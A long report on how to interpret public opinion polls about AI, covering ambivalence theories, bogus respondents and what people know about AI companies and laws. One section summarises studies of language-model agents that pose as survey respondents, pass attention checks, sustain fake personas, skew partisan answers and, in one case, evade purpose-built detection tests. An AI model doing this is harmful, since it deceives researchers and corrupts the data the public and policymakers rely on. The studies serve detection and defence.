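Zaller and Feldman use the term "consideration" for any reason, whether an argument or a feeling, to favour one side of an issue. They assume that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues (ambivalence). Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, though recent thoughts are more likely to (accessibility). People then answer by averaging the considerations they have in mind (response). Someone who often thinks about a subject may average many, while someone answering quickly on an unfamiliar subject may have only one.

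Suppose a woman has six considerations about whether AI threatens human survival. Three are worrying: a film about killer machines, a news report of AI agents breaking into a company's computers, and a scientist's warning on the radio. Three are reassuring: a chatbot that helped her dispute a hospital bill, a phone assistant that can't understand her accent, and her memory of the millennium bug, which did far less damage than people had feared. Whenever a pollster calls, she thinks of two of the six at random. She answers "very concerned" if both are worrying, "not so concerned" if both are reassuring, and "somewhat concerned" if she thinks of one of each.

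A respondent who thinks of a chatbot and a phone assistant one day, and of a film and a break-in another, will sincerely give opposite answers on the two days.

Three of the 15 possible pairs are worrying, three are reassuring and nine are mixed. She will therefore say "very concerned" 20% of the time, "not so concerned" 20% and "somewhat concerned" 60%, and will give the same answer in two interviews only 44% of the time (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6²). Real answers can be about as unsteady. Zaller and Feldman looked at two questions that American interviewers asked the same people twice in 1980, six months apart. They found that 45 to 55% gave the same answer both times, when about 30% would have done so by chance.

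This woman is evenly divided, yet a pollster who counts "somewhat concerned" as concerned would count her as concerned 80% of the time. If everyone were like her, the pollster would report that 80% of the country is concerned. This figure assumes that she answers "somewhat" rather than "not so" concerned when her thoughts are mixed, which seems likely but isn't certain.

Now suppose the break-in is back in the news, so she is sure to think of it. Her second thought still comes at random from the remaining two worrying and three reassuring ones. She will say "very concerned" 40% of the time, twice as often as before, and will never say "not so concerned", even though she has learned nothing new. Many other people would move in the same direction that week, and many would move back once the story faded.

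If a pollster could ask the same person the same question hundreds of times, her average answer would be steady. Achen would call that average her true opinion and the variation around it error. Zaller and Feldman accept that people have a steady average, but they think much of the variation reflects real thoughts.

### Asking people what was on their minds

*Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) first reported the experiment behind the theory. Interviewers telephoned 457 Americans in May 1987 and reached 360 of them again in June. Both times they asked whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, whether it should make special efforts to help Black Americans, and whether it should provide more services or fewer.

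A random half of the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. Interviewers read the question to the other half but asked what came to mind about its main ideas before taking an answer. The first method should reveal the thoughts behind an answer, and the second should bring up a wider range of thoughts about the subject. Coders then recorded which side each remark favoured.

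People who talked first made about four relevant remarks per question, and even the least informed usually made two or three. In a single interview, 37 to 54% of this half made remarks on both sides, depending on the question. Over the two interviews, 61 to 79% did. When Zaller and Feldman later also counted people who said they were torn or made a two-sided comment, about 75% of those who talked first showed some ambivalence, compared with 36 to 48% of those who answered first.

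The theory predicts that people whose remarks all favour one side will repeat their answers, while people whose remarks are evenly balanced will repeat them about half the time. Among the half who answered first, 87 to 96% of people with one-sided remarks gave the same answer in both months, compared with 50 to 59% of those with balanced remarks. The balanced groups had only 7 to 11 people per question, so their figures are rough, but the rates for people whose remarks leaned partly to one side fell in between. The pattern was weaker in the other half.

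Most of these people didn't seem to notice the conflict. Mixed remarks across the two interviews predicted well who would change their answer, but mixed remarks within one interview barely predicted it. The teacher sounded certain both times. Asking people how sure they are about AI may therefore fail to identify those whose answers will change.

People may also invent reasons for an answer they have just given. Someone who switched sides for no reason between May and June would then defend a different side each time and look ambivalent. Remarks made after an answer did match it more closely, with an average correlation of about 0.70, compared with about 0.40 for remarks made before it. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this gap to errors in recording answers.

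The answers were also more stable than the thoughts that supposedly produced them. Among people who answered first, the overall lean of their remarks correlated at 0.35 to 0.56 between interviews, while their answers correlated at 0.58 to 0.77. Either coding mistakes or a settled feeling that people didn't put into words could explain the difference.

Another failed prediction was that making people think first would produce steadier answers, because they normally answer from only one or two thoughts. Among the least politically aware, answers on job guarantees correlated at only 0.45 between interviews for those who talked before answering, compared with 0.68 for those who answered first. This wasn't a fair comparison, because interviewers gave only the answer-first half an explicit way to say they had no interest in a question. In that half, 38% of the least aware gave no opinion, against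 4% in the other, so its remaining answers came from a more selected group.

Zaller and Feldman also consider an explanation from the psychologist Timothy Wilson, whose experiments suggest that people who are asked for reasons dwell on arguments and neglect their feelings. If many people's view of AI and extinction is mostly fear, asking them to explain it first could make their answers reflect their feelings less accurately.

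Experiments on question order give the theory better support. In a Cold War survey of Americans, 37% of one half of the sample said they would let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, and 73% of that half then said they would let communist reporters in. The first question presumably made people think about fairness.

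Someone who is guessing might follow such a hint too. But the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and his colleagues found that question order moved only the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important, by 19 percentage points on average. It would be odd to say that such people have no opinion.

### How messages become considerations

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller, 1992) extended the theory to explain where considerations come from. In its receive-accept-sample model, a person first has to receive a message, which is more likely if she follows politics or if the message is widespread. She then accepts or rejects it. An accepted message becomes one of her considerations, and she may draw on it when she next answers a poll.

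People tend to reject messages that conflict with their values or party loyalties, but only if they know enough to recognise the conflict. A voter who dislikes regulation may accept a plea for "responsible AI" without realising that it means licences for AI labs. Paying attention makes people more likely to hear a message, but also more likely to resist it if it goes against their politics.

Take a message that conflicts with the politics of three people, with invented probabilities:

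- An inattentive person has a 10% chance of hearing it and an 80% chance of accepting it if she does, so the chance that it persuades her is 8%.
- For a moderately attentive person both chances are 50%, which gives 25%.
- A very attentive person has a 90% chance of hearing it but only a 10% chance of accepting it, which gives 9%.

The moderately attentive person is the easiest to persuade because she hears a good deal and lacks the knowledge to reject much of it. But this depends on how widely the message spreads. If it is so common that the inattentive person has a 70% chance of hearing it, her chance of being persuaded rises to 56%. The moderately attentive person's chance would be lower than that even if she were certain to hear the message.

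Zaller's main evidence comes from the Vietnam War. Looking back at his book in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) points to the years from 1964 to 1966, when arguments for the war were prominent and arguments against it were only beginning to spread. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. The two groups would have had little reason to move in opposite directions if liberals had simply been reasoning their way to a position.

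Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, found much less support for the model in the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over free trade with the United States. As the model predicts, more politically aware voters were more likely to know where the parties stood on closer ties. About 65% of the most aware third knew, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who knew the parties' positions, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion on free trade to their party and general outlook. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in such a heated campaign, anyone who hears the messages can connect them to their values. They also warn that the model's predictions depend on how intense and familiar a message is, which researchers can too easily decide after seeing the results.

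If AI doesn't yet fit clearly into people's existing politics, even attentive people have little reason to reject a message about it. Dobrzynska and Blais note that under the model, highly aware people with no relevant leaning should accept messages from both sides and end up ambivalent. Following AI news closely could then give someone more conflicting considerations, so knowledge wouldn't guarantee a steady answer.

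Zaller now thinks his book gave too little attention to opinions that political leaders can't easily shape. He still attributes much of the unsteadiness in less informed people's answers to unresolved ambivalence, but says the question of what people mean by their answers is "a long way from being resolved".

### A lasting feeling without the reasons

The theory of on-line processing offers a different explanation of why people struggle to justify their views. In this account, people judge information as they receive it (“on-line”), update their overall feeling about the person or thing concerned, and then forget the details. When a pollster calls, they report the feeling. A woman might read about an AI accident, become a little more uneasy about AI, and a month later remember the unease but not the accident.

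Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995), in *The Responsive Voter*, tested this on 356 adults from Long Island, New York. They rated a list of policy positions and personal traits, then read a one-page fact sheet on two invented candidates for Congress. Interviewers called the participants back 1 to 31 days later and reached 211 of them. About 54% couldn't recall any issue that either candidate had addressed, yet most of those who had rated the candidates earlier still knew which one they liked.

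People's ratings of the candidates also reflected the forgotten information. The ratings correlated at 0.28 for the Democrat and 0.38 for the Republican with how much people had liked the positions on the fact sheet. The correlations with how much they liked the positions they could still remember were weaker, at 0.24 and 0.19, and mostly disappeared once Lodge and colleagues allowed for party loyalty and the fact sheet itself. The effects are modest, but they show that someone who has forgotten the facts may still have a view based on them.

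Zaller and Feldman reply that researchers had found on-line processing only in judgments of people, and that policy issues are too numerous and obscure for anyone to keep updating a feeling about each one. The point about policy issues seems right for a particular licensing rule. But AI as a whole, or a well-known company, is more like a candidate, because people keep hearing about it and can come to like or distrust it. Someone who can't explain why AI worries her may still have a lasting attitude towards it.

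### What the three accounts predict

The table compares the accounts on five kinds of evidence. Placebo questions ask about something invented, such as a law that doesn't exist. Structure, which political scientists call constraint, is how well a person's opinions predict one another. Cues are signals such as a party's or a famous person's support for a proposal. People with a running feeling about AI should mostly fit the "real opinion" column, even if they can't give reasons.

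| Evidence | No opinion | Real opinion measured with error | Answer assembled on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo questions | Many people take a side, with little connection to their other views | Few people take a side, except by mistaking the invented thing for a real one | Many people take a side, based on what the wording brings to mind |
| Structure | Weak outside the small group who care about the subject | Strong after correcting for error | Uneven, and stronger when questions bring the same considerations to mind |
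| Stability | A few people answer steadily and the rest answer unpredictably | Single answers vary, but averages of several questions are steady | Answers vary around a lasting lean, most of all among ambivalent people, and news moves many the same way |
| Cues | A cue gives guessers an answer to pick, with no lasting effect | A cue has little effect unless it clarifies the question | A cue has a large effect on ambivalent people |
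| Information | Some people form a first opinion | Views change only if the information bears on people's reasons | People gain a consideration, and its effect fades as they stop thinking about it |

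## Whether the respondents are real people paying attention

All three accounts assume that a person read the question and tried to answer it, which isn't true of every answer in an online poll. Some honest people answer with as little thought as possible, some people click through surveys under a false identity to collect the reward, and some answers come from software. A pollster can delete the answers from cheats and software without losing anything, but honest people in a hurry are still members of the public whose views count.

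### Honest people who take shortcuts

The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the standard theory of hurried answers in 1991. He borrowed the word "satisficing", meaning settling for something good enough. To answer a question carefully, people have to work out what it means, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgment and match that judgment to one of the options. Satisficers take these steps half-heartedly or skip some. Krosnick argued that people satisfice more when the question is difficult, when they are less able to think it through and when they have little motivation.

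The usual signs that respondents aren't paying attention are finishing very fast, agreeing with every statement and giving the same answer all the way down a grid of questions. None of these is proof, since someone who ticks "very concerned" on every line may mean it. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight gave 1,690 American adults a grid of six worries about AI. Between 43% and 51% were very concerned about each of five of them, including cyberattacks (51%) and AI systems that humans can't shut down (46%), but only 25% were very concerned about the United States falling behind China. So at least half of the people who were very concerned about cyberattacks must have given a different answer about China.

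Questions about AI and human survival are abstract and difficult, so Krosnick's theory predicts a lot of satisficing on them. That wouldn't show that people have no opinion, because a distracted respondent might tick "somewhat concerned" whether he has distrusted AI for years or has no view at all. In the first case, his answer is a poor measurement of a real view.

### People who answer for the reward

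A bogus respondent is a person or program that gives insincere survey answers to earn a reward or distort the results. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) looked for them in more than 60,000 interviews for Pew Research Center. In March and April 2019 they gave the same questionnaire to at least 10,000 people from each of six sources: three opt-in panels, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and two panels that recruit by post from random addresses. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived abroad, gave several written answers unrelated to the questions, or approved of everything.

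By this definition, 7% of respondents from the paid-task site were bogus, as were 4 to 6% on the opt-in panels and 1% on each address-based panel. The bogus respondents strongly favoured positive answers. 78% approved of President Trump, yet 84% approved of his predecessor's health care law. Some wrote "Great product" whatever the question was, presumably because they mistook the poll for market research.

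Part of this pattern is circular, because approving of everything was one way to be classified as bogus. But the pattern remained after Kennedy and colleagues set those people aside. Among the other bogus respondents, 71% of those who wrote irrelevant answers and 80% of those who took the survey more than once approved of the health care law, compared with about 50% of the public in another poll that spring. In a follow-up experiment that varied the order of the options, people who approved of everything still chose the positive ones, so they weren't just clicking whatever came first.

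Standard checks caught few of the bogus respondents. About 84% passed a question that told them which answer to pick, and 87% passed a check for answering too quickly.

Most of them were probably human. The gibberish in the written answers was full of letters from the middle of the keyboard, which are easier for a person to hit but no easier for a program. When asked what elected leaders in Washington should get done, 117 people pasted text from biographies of George Washington.

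Leib Litman, a psychologist who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, also thinks people rather than bots cause most of the trouble. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how his team studied respondents with a history of bad answers on MTurk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. The team showed them pictures of things with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96% gave the Indian name. Some of them then appeared on video calls. The respondents also said yes more often than no, perhaps to qualify for more surveys.

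Sometimes the company selling survey answers falsifies them. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market* describes a scheme at two American market research firms, Op4G and Slice. From 2014 until early 2025, staff paid people they called "ants" to pose as ordinary panel members, and in recent years false data brought in about 90% of the firms' revenue. According to the *Op4G plea agreement* (2026), clients discarded surveys that were finished too quickly or came repeatedly from one internet address. The conspirators told the ants how long to spend on each survey and encouraged them to hide their addresses. The radio station WZID reports at least 64 alleged victims, including Google and several universities. The case shows how little a client can learn from the standard checks when the supplier knows them, though it doesn't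 show that any AI poll used false data.

### Why rare answers and small groups suffer most

The formula for mixing people with and without a view also works for bogus respondents. Suppose 5% of a sample are bogus and always say yes. If 70% of the genuine respondents say yes, the poll will show 0.95 × 70% + 5% = 71.5%, an error too small to mislead anyone. If only 2% of them say yes, the poll will show 6.9%, more than three times the true figure.

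In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the poll "almost certainly wrong". When Pew put the question to a random sample by post, only 3% of young adults agreed, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. If bogus respondents explain the whole difference and all of them agreed, they made up about 17.5% of the under-30s in the first poll (0.825 × 3% + 17.5% = 20%). Kennedy and colleagues found only 4 to 7% in whole samples, so bogus respondents must have been much more common among people who gave their age as under 30.

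Something similar happened with ethnicity in the 2019 interviews. Of the bogus respondents, 30% said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents, perhaps because anyone clicking at random on a yes-or-no question says yes half the time. By my arithmetic, about 12% of the self-described Hispanic respondents were bogus, compared with 4% of the whole sample.

Pew warned in March 2024 that opt-in polls can mislead, especially about young and Hispanic adults. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) extends the warning to rare beliefs and behaviours, including support for political violence, but says opt-in polls can match better polls on what adults overall think about a topic.

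A small number of false answers can also create a trend. In 2025 the Bible Society used YouGov surveys to report a "quiet revival" in British churchgoing. Monthly attendance in England and Wales had apparently risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. If attendance had really stayed at 8%, just 4.3% of the sample falsely saying yes would have produced the 12%. A random-sample survey cited by Pew Research Center found that attendance among people aged 18 to 34 fell from 8% to 6%.

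The Bible Society withdrew the report in March 2026. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* quotes the society's explanation that YouGov's filters for foreign, repeated and inattentive responses had partly failed in 2024 because of human error. Comparisons over time are reliable only if the share of bogus respondents stays the same.

### Automated answers

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses a language model to take surveys. He gave it a new profile for each run, including age, income, state and party, and it kept its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question called for something few people can do, such as writing computer code in an old language, it nearly always declined. Each survey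 cost about five cents to complete, and a typical survey pays $1.50.

When Westwood also instructed the program to favour one party, its answers about the president and the next election swung almost completely, while the party it claimed to belong to hardly changed. He then calculated that, in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, 10 to 52 such respondents per poll could have changed which candidate was ahead.

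These results show that a program can pass the tests, but not that many programs are taking polls. Litman compares the difference to that between robbing a piggy bank and robbing a bank vault. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that a program on a real panel would also need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid suspicion over many surveys. One of the five researchers works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest, but the distinction is sound. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) makes a similar case for its own panel, whose members must confirm an American mobile number and can take only a limited number of surveys.

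Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how common automated answers are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one that Prolific funded. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detection tool.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people in person. They kept five tests that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed, such as a check of whether the typing rhythm looked human. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of the five, while every agent that ran without human help or inside knowledge of the tests did. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific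 to 41% on MTurk. The team published its materials.

Verasight's rate was 8.6%, or 9 people out of 105, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text from elsewhere, which seems to be common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question.

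An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that escaped detection. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody would run it for profit. But the loss wouldn't stop someone who wanted to influence AI policy, since 52 such answers would cost about $324. Getting 52 accounts onto a panel and into the right poll would be harder.

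Zhang and colleagues also found that automated answers had distorted the results of a question about AI. They asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. MTurk's average was well above that of the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the suspect responses were removed.

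### How AI pollsters recruit and screen

| Poll | How people join | Main protection against false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Letters to randomly chosen addresses | One account each and fewer than two surveys a month on average |
| AP-NORC | Recruiters contact randomly chosen households | People can't volunteer |
| Quinnipiac | Calls to random telephone numbers | A live interviewer speaks to each person |
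| Verasight | Random addresses, random text messages and online recruitment | Confirmed mobile numbers, attention checks and removal of very fast responses |
| YouGov | People sign up online | Filters for foreign, repeated and inattentive responses |
| Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development* | Prolific members, 11 chosen at random each day | Prolific's checks on its members |

Much of the difference in risk comes from how much money a cheater can make. Pew calculates that someone with five automated accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel who let AI answer everything would earn about $22 a month.

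Random recruitment doesn't make people pay attention, though. In the 2019 interviews, 13 to 19% of people on the address-based panels left at least two of six written questions blank or said they didn't know, compared with 1 to 2% of the opt-in respondents, who had to write something. When Kennedy and colleagues later let opt-in panel members skip questions, 5% did so at least twice. So requiring answers can make a poll look more complete while hiding how many people had nothing to say.

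### Which findings about AI are exposed

The large majorities would probably remain if bogus respondents were removed. YouGov found that 65% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. If 5% of its sample were bogus and all of them chose that answer, the share among genuine respondents would be 63%. For that share to be 50%, 30% of the sample would have to be bogus and all choose that answer. Among the platforms that Zhang and colleagues tested, only MTurk had a failure rate that high.

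Only 1% of respondents in the same poll said AI was moving too slowly, which limits how many could have been clicking at random. If random clickers had chosen evenly among the three speeds and "not sure", they could have made up at most about 4% of the sample, or 6% allowing for rounding.

Support for safety rules is also about as high in a telephone poll, where people can't sign themselves up. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported making AI companies submit their most powerful systems to independent review before release. In Quinnipiac's telephone poll, about 91% of those who took a side on independent safety standards were in favour. The questions differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but if fraud had produced Verasight's result, it would be a strange coincidence for it to be so close to Quinnipiac's.

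Verasight's survey also contains an accidental check for respondents who are positive about everything. Verasight asked whether various industries do more good than harm, and only 7% of respondents, and 6% of adults under 30, said tobacco companies do. Respondents who approve of everything can't be more common than that, but this check would not detect a program that gives believable answers.

The effect of bogus respondents on questions about worry is harder to predict. Someone who says yes to everything would support both AI regulation and AI development. But someone who treats AI as a product to praise might say he isn't concerned about it, which would make the poll understate concern.

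Respondents who agree without reading the question could distort the average level of support for AI development more than they could distort the majorities for regulation. Jones has polled Americans daily since April 2024 on whether they support further development of AI, with answers from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The average fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30 days before June 2026. If 15% of the recent respondents had strongly agreed without reading the question, everyone else would have averaged about zero, meaning the public was neutral rather than mildly supportive. Prolific's 6% failure rate makes a share that high unlikely. The decline is more reliable than the level, because such respondents could have produced it only if they had been much more common in 2024.

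Poll estimates of rare views deserve the most suspicion. If an opt-in poll found that 7% of Americans supported sabotaging data centres to stop AI, the true figure could easily be 2%, and the published number would alarm people for no reason. The same goes for estimates of views that few young adults hold.

Larger differences between age groups can remain even when many responses are fraudulent. Verasight found that 34% of adults under 30 were very concerned about AI systems that humans can't control or shut down, compared with 56% of those over 65. If young people were actually as worried as those over 65, a figure of 34% would require about 39% of the young respondents to be bogus, with none of the bogus ones choosing "very concerned". Satisficing is a more plausible explanation, because half of the young respondents chose the middle option, "somewhat concerned". But 49% of the young respondents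 said they were not at all concerned about falling behind China, so they weren't all choosing the middle option out of habit.

A pollster could test whether fraud matters for the majorities by asking an opt-in panel and an address-based panel the same AI questions in the same week. With about 2,000 people on each panel, the comparison would be accurate to within roughly 3 points, before allowing for weighting. The questionnaire should include a claim that almost nobody can truthfully make, and half of each sample should see the policy questions with the wording reversed. The pollster could then publish the opt-in results with and without the suspect respondents. If the majorities on the two panels differed by only a few points, fraud couldn't be producing them. If a large difference remained after the suspects were removed, either the checks had missed many of them or the panels had attracted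 people with different views. Interviewing some of the opt-in members by video would help to show which.

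## What people know about AI, its makers and its laws

People can answer a poll carefully and honestly and still know almost nothing about the subject. How informed the public looks depends on how a pollster checks. Asking people how much they have heard about AI measures claimed awareness, which is high. Asking which names on a list they have heard of measures recognition, which is high for ChatGPT and much lower for most AI companies. Only questions with right answers test knowledge, and there is little evidence from such questions, all of it poor.

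### How much people say they have heard

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 48% of Americans had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and another 48% had heard "a little". The "a lot" share was already 47% in 2025, and Pew removed a short introduction to the question in 2026, so it's hard to tell whether awareness changed over the last year. Awareness of chatbots rose more clearly, with the share who had heard a lot about them growing from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026.

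These figures are high compared with those for older institutions. In Marquette Law School's *Supreme Court Poll November 5* (2025), 30% of adults had heard or read a lot about the US Supreme Court in the past month, 60% a little and 10% nothing. Asking about a single month lowers Marquette's figures, but the public doesn't seem unusually cut off from news about AI.

People who tell a poll they have heard "a lot" about AI may know little about it. Someone who has seen hundreds of chatbot advertisements could truthfully choose that answer, and so could an engineer who builds chatbots.

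### Companies, products and executives

Recognising a name on a list is easier than remembering it unaided, so recognition figures tend to overstate what people know. In March, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, asked 2,187 registered voters from YouGov's panel which companies on a list they had heard of. At least 92% recognised each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, while 74% recognised OpenAI, 54% the chipmaker Nvidia, 47% Anthropic, 42% the Chinese company DeepSeek and 15% Elon Musk's xAI. Only 1.8% said they had heard of a company that the researchers had invented, so few people can have been ticking names at random.

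Many people know a product but not its maker. In June, Verasight asked its 1,690 respondents which AI tools they had heard of. The table compares their answers with those of the registered voters.

| Company | Had heard of the company (Alvarez and colleagues) | Had heard of its AI tool (Verasight) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | Gemini, 83% |
| OpenAI | 74% | ChatGPT, 90% |
| Anthropic | 47% | Claude, 51% |
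| DeepSeek | 42% | DeepSeek, 31% |
| xAI | 15% | Grok, 51% |

The two polls differ by 11 points on DeepSeek, even though the company and its chatbot have the same name. The polls had different samples, dates and lists, so a gap of that size between the columns means little. The 36-point gap between xAI and Grok is much too large to dismiss in this way, though Verasight helped respondents by printing Musk's name beside Grok. The headline "Only 15% of voters have heard of xAI" would be accurate but misleading about how many know that Musk has an AI company.

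Only 4% of Verasight's respondents recognised none of the eight tools it listed, so nearly everyone probably has some idea what "AI companies" means. But Verasight's panel may be more familiar with AI than the public is. Only 24% of its respondents said they never use AI tools, whereas 51% of Pew's said in February that they don't use chatbots.

Recognition of AI companies varies across the electorate by gender, party, education and age. Alvarez and colleagues found that men were 25.5 percentage points more likely than women to have heard of Nvidia, and about 12 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic, DeepSeek or xAI. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, by 20 points, and OpenAI, by 10. Recognition of Anthropic was 26 points higher among people with a postgraduate degree than among those with a high school education or less. Recognition of DeepSeek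 was 29 points higher among voters aged 18 to 30 than among those aged 65 and over, although older voters were more likely to know the big technology companies.

Althaus's worry about informed minorities applies here. If a pollster interviewed equal numbers of men and women and kept only those who had heard of Nvidia, about 62% of the remaining sample would be men.

The people who run the companies are even less familiar. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that 50% of 2,000 adults surveyed in April were not familiar with Anthropic's chief executive. Another 24% knew of him but were neither favourable nor unfavourable, so only about a quarter had a view of him. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman was better known, with 31% not familiar with him and 24% neutral.

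Four months later, The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reported a survey by the broadcaster CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab. More than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 said they didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. If half of that age group had never heard of him, as was the case among all adults in April, then at least 25% of the age group said they distrusted him without knowing who he was.

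More young people may have known of him by August, but that would resolve the puzzle only if nearly all of them did. One explanation is that people distrust strangers, in which case their answer is sincere but doesn't reflect a view of Amodei himself. Another is that they were judging technology bosses in general. About 70% also distrusted Altman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg is far better known than Amodei, so their similar scores suggest that many respondents weren't judging each man individually.

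It is fairer to compare public knowledge of technology executives with public knowledge of politicians than to expect people to know everyone. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which the polling company Morning Consult conducted among 1,800 registered voters in December 2025, asked for favourable or unfavourable opinions with a "don't know" option. On Altman, 44% chose "don't know" or had no opinion, compared with 18% on Zuckerberg. YouGov's *New York Politics* (2025) used almost the same answer scale with 1,107 adult citizens from across the country. In that poll, 24% answered "don't know" about Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, 38% about Hakeem Jeffries, who leads them in the House, and 53% about Kirsten Gillibrand, a senator since 2009. Americans are therefore only slightly less likely to have a view of Altman than of Jeffries.

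### A question with a right answer

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what people know instead of asking them to rate themselves. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. One question asked how systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work, with three possible answers:

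- They are very large models that can predict patterns in text, pictures and videos.
- They are very large models that have developed a form of intelligence by replicating the workings of the human brain.
- They are very large models that use an elaborate set of predefined rules to understand the context and give plausible answers.

The first answer is correct. To encourage people to try, the researchers picked one of the knowledge questions at random and paid 50 cents, in dollars or euros, to anyone who had answered it correctly. Only 24% of people chose the correct answer about AI.

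If nobody had known anything and everyone had picked an answer at random, about 33% would have been right. Any knowledge at all should have raised the score. If a share k of people know the answer and the rest guess evenly, then:

expected share correct = k + (1 − k)/3

This can't be less than one third. Bad luck can't explain the 24% either, because it comes from a group of 3,304 people, and chance would rarely move the score of a group that size by more than about 1.6 points. The score was nearly identical in the full sample.

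So some people must have been drawn towards the wrong answers. Let m be the share who reliably choose a wrong one. The expected score is then k + (1 − k − m)/3, and setting this equal to 0.24 gives:

m = 0.28 + 2k

Even if nobody knew the answer, at least 28% of people must have favoured a wrong option rather than guessing evenly. If 10% knew it, that minimum rises to 48%. The more people knew the answer, the more must have been mistaken to keep the average so low.

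This pattern suggests a shared misconception, because people who were only guessing would spread their answers across the options. But they may have formed the misconception only when they were asked. Someone who had never wondered how chatbots work might reason on the spot that computers follow rules, so a chatbot must too. Another might take the word "intelligence" literally and choose the answer about the brain. Zaller and Feldman would expect improvised answers like these, which would lower the score just as long-held beliefs would.

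The wording could also have lowered the score. The neural networks behind chatbots are loosely inspired by the brain, so a few people who knew something about AI may have chosen the second answer. But respondents were paid to answer online and could have looked up the correct answer, which would have made the public seem better informed than it is.

Either mistake could affect how people think about danger. Someone who believes a chatbot follows rules written by programmers will probably expect the programmers to fix bad behaviour by changing a rule. But nobody writes most of a language model's behaviour line by line, which is one reason developers find it hard to control. This doesn't show that correcting such beliefs would make people more worried.

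People were no better informed about automation. Battiston and colleagues asked respondents how many industrial robots there were per 1,000 workers in their country. About 12% came within five of the right number, and more than half guessed too high. Because people could name any number, it is hard to say how many would have come that close by pure guessing, but the lopsided errors resemble those that Kuklinski and colleagues found on welfare.

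One question about how language models work covers only a small part of what people might know about AI, and their answers may have changed in two years. Knowing how the models work is also less useful for judging a policy, such as safety tests, than knowing what current systems can do, who checks them now and what has already gone wrong.

### Laws and proposals

Some of the best evidence on whether people have heard of AI laws comes from Germany. In June 2023, the polling company Forsa telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over for the German government. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a statistical model of the answers to estimate that about 23% of people had heard of the European Union's planned AI regulation. Awareness ranged from 7% of people with no interest in AI to 40% of those with a very strong interest.

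From the same survey, Cremaschi and colleagues estimate that only 32% of people who felt very well informed about AI had heard of the regulation, the largest AI law in the world, compared with 14% of those who felt very poorly informed. People's ratings of their own knowledge are therefore somewhat informative, but people who feel well informed about AI often don't know about AI policy.

About 90% of the respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. About 77% had never heard of the EU regulation, yet only 8% said they didn't know whether it was appropriate, so roughly two-thirds of the sample or more must have judged a law that was new to them. They may have had firm views about regulating AI in general, but they must have formed their opinion of this particular regulation while answering the survey.

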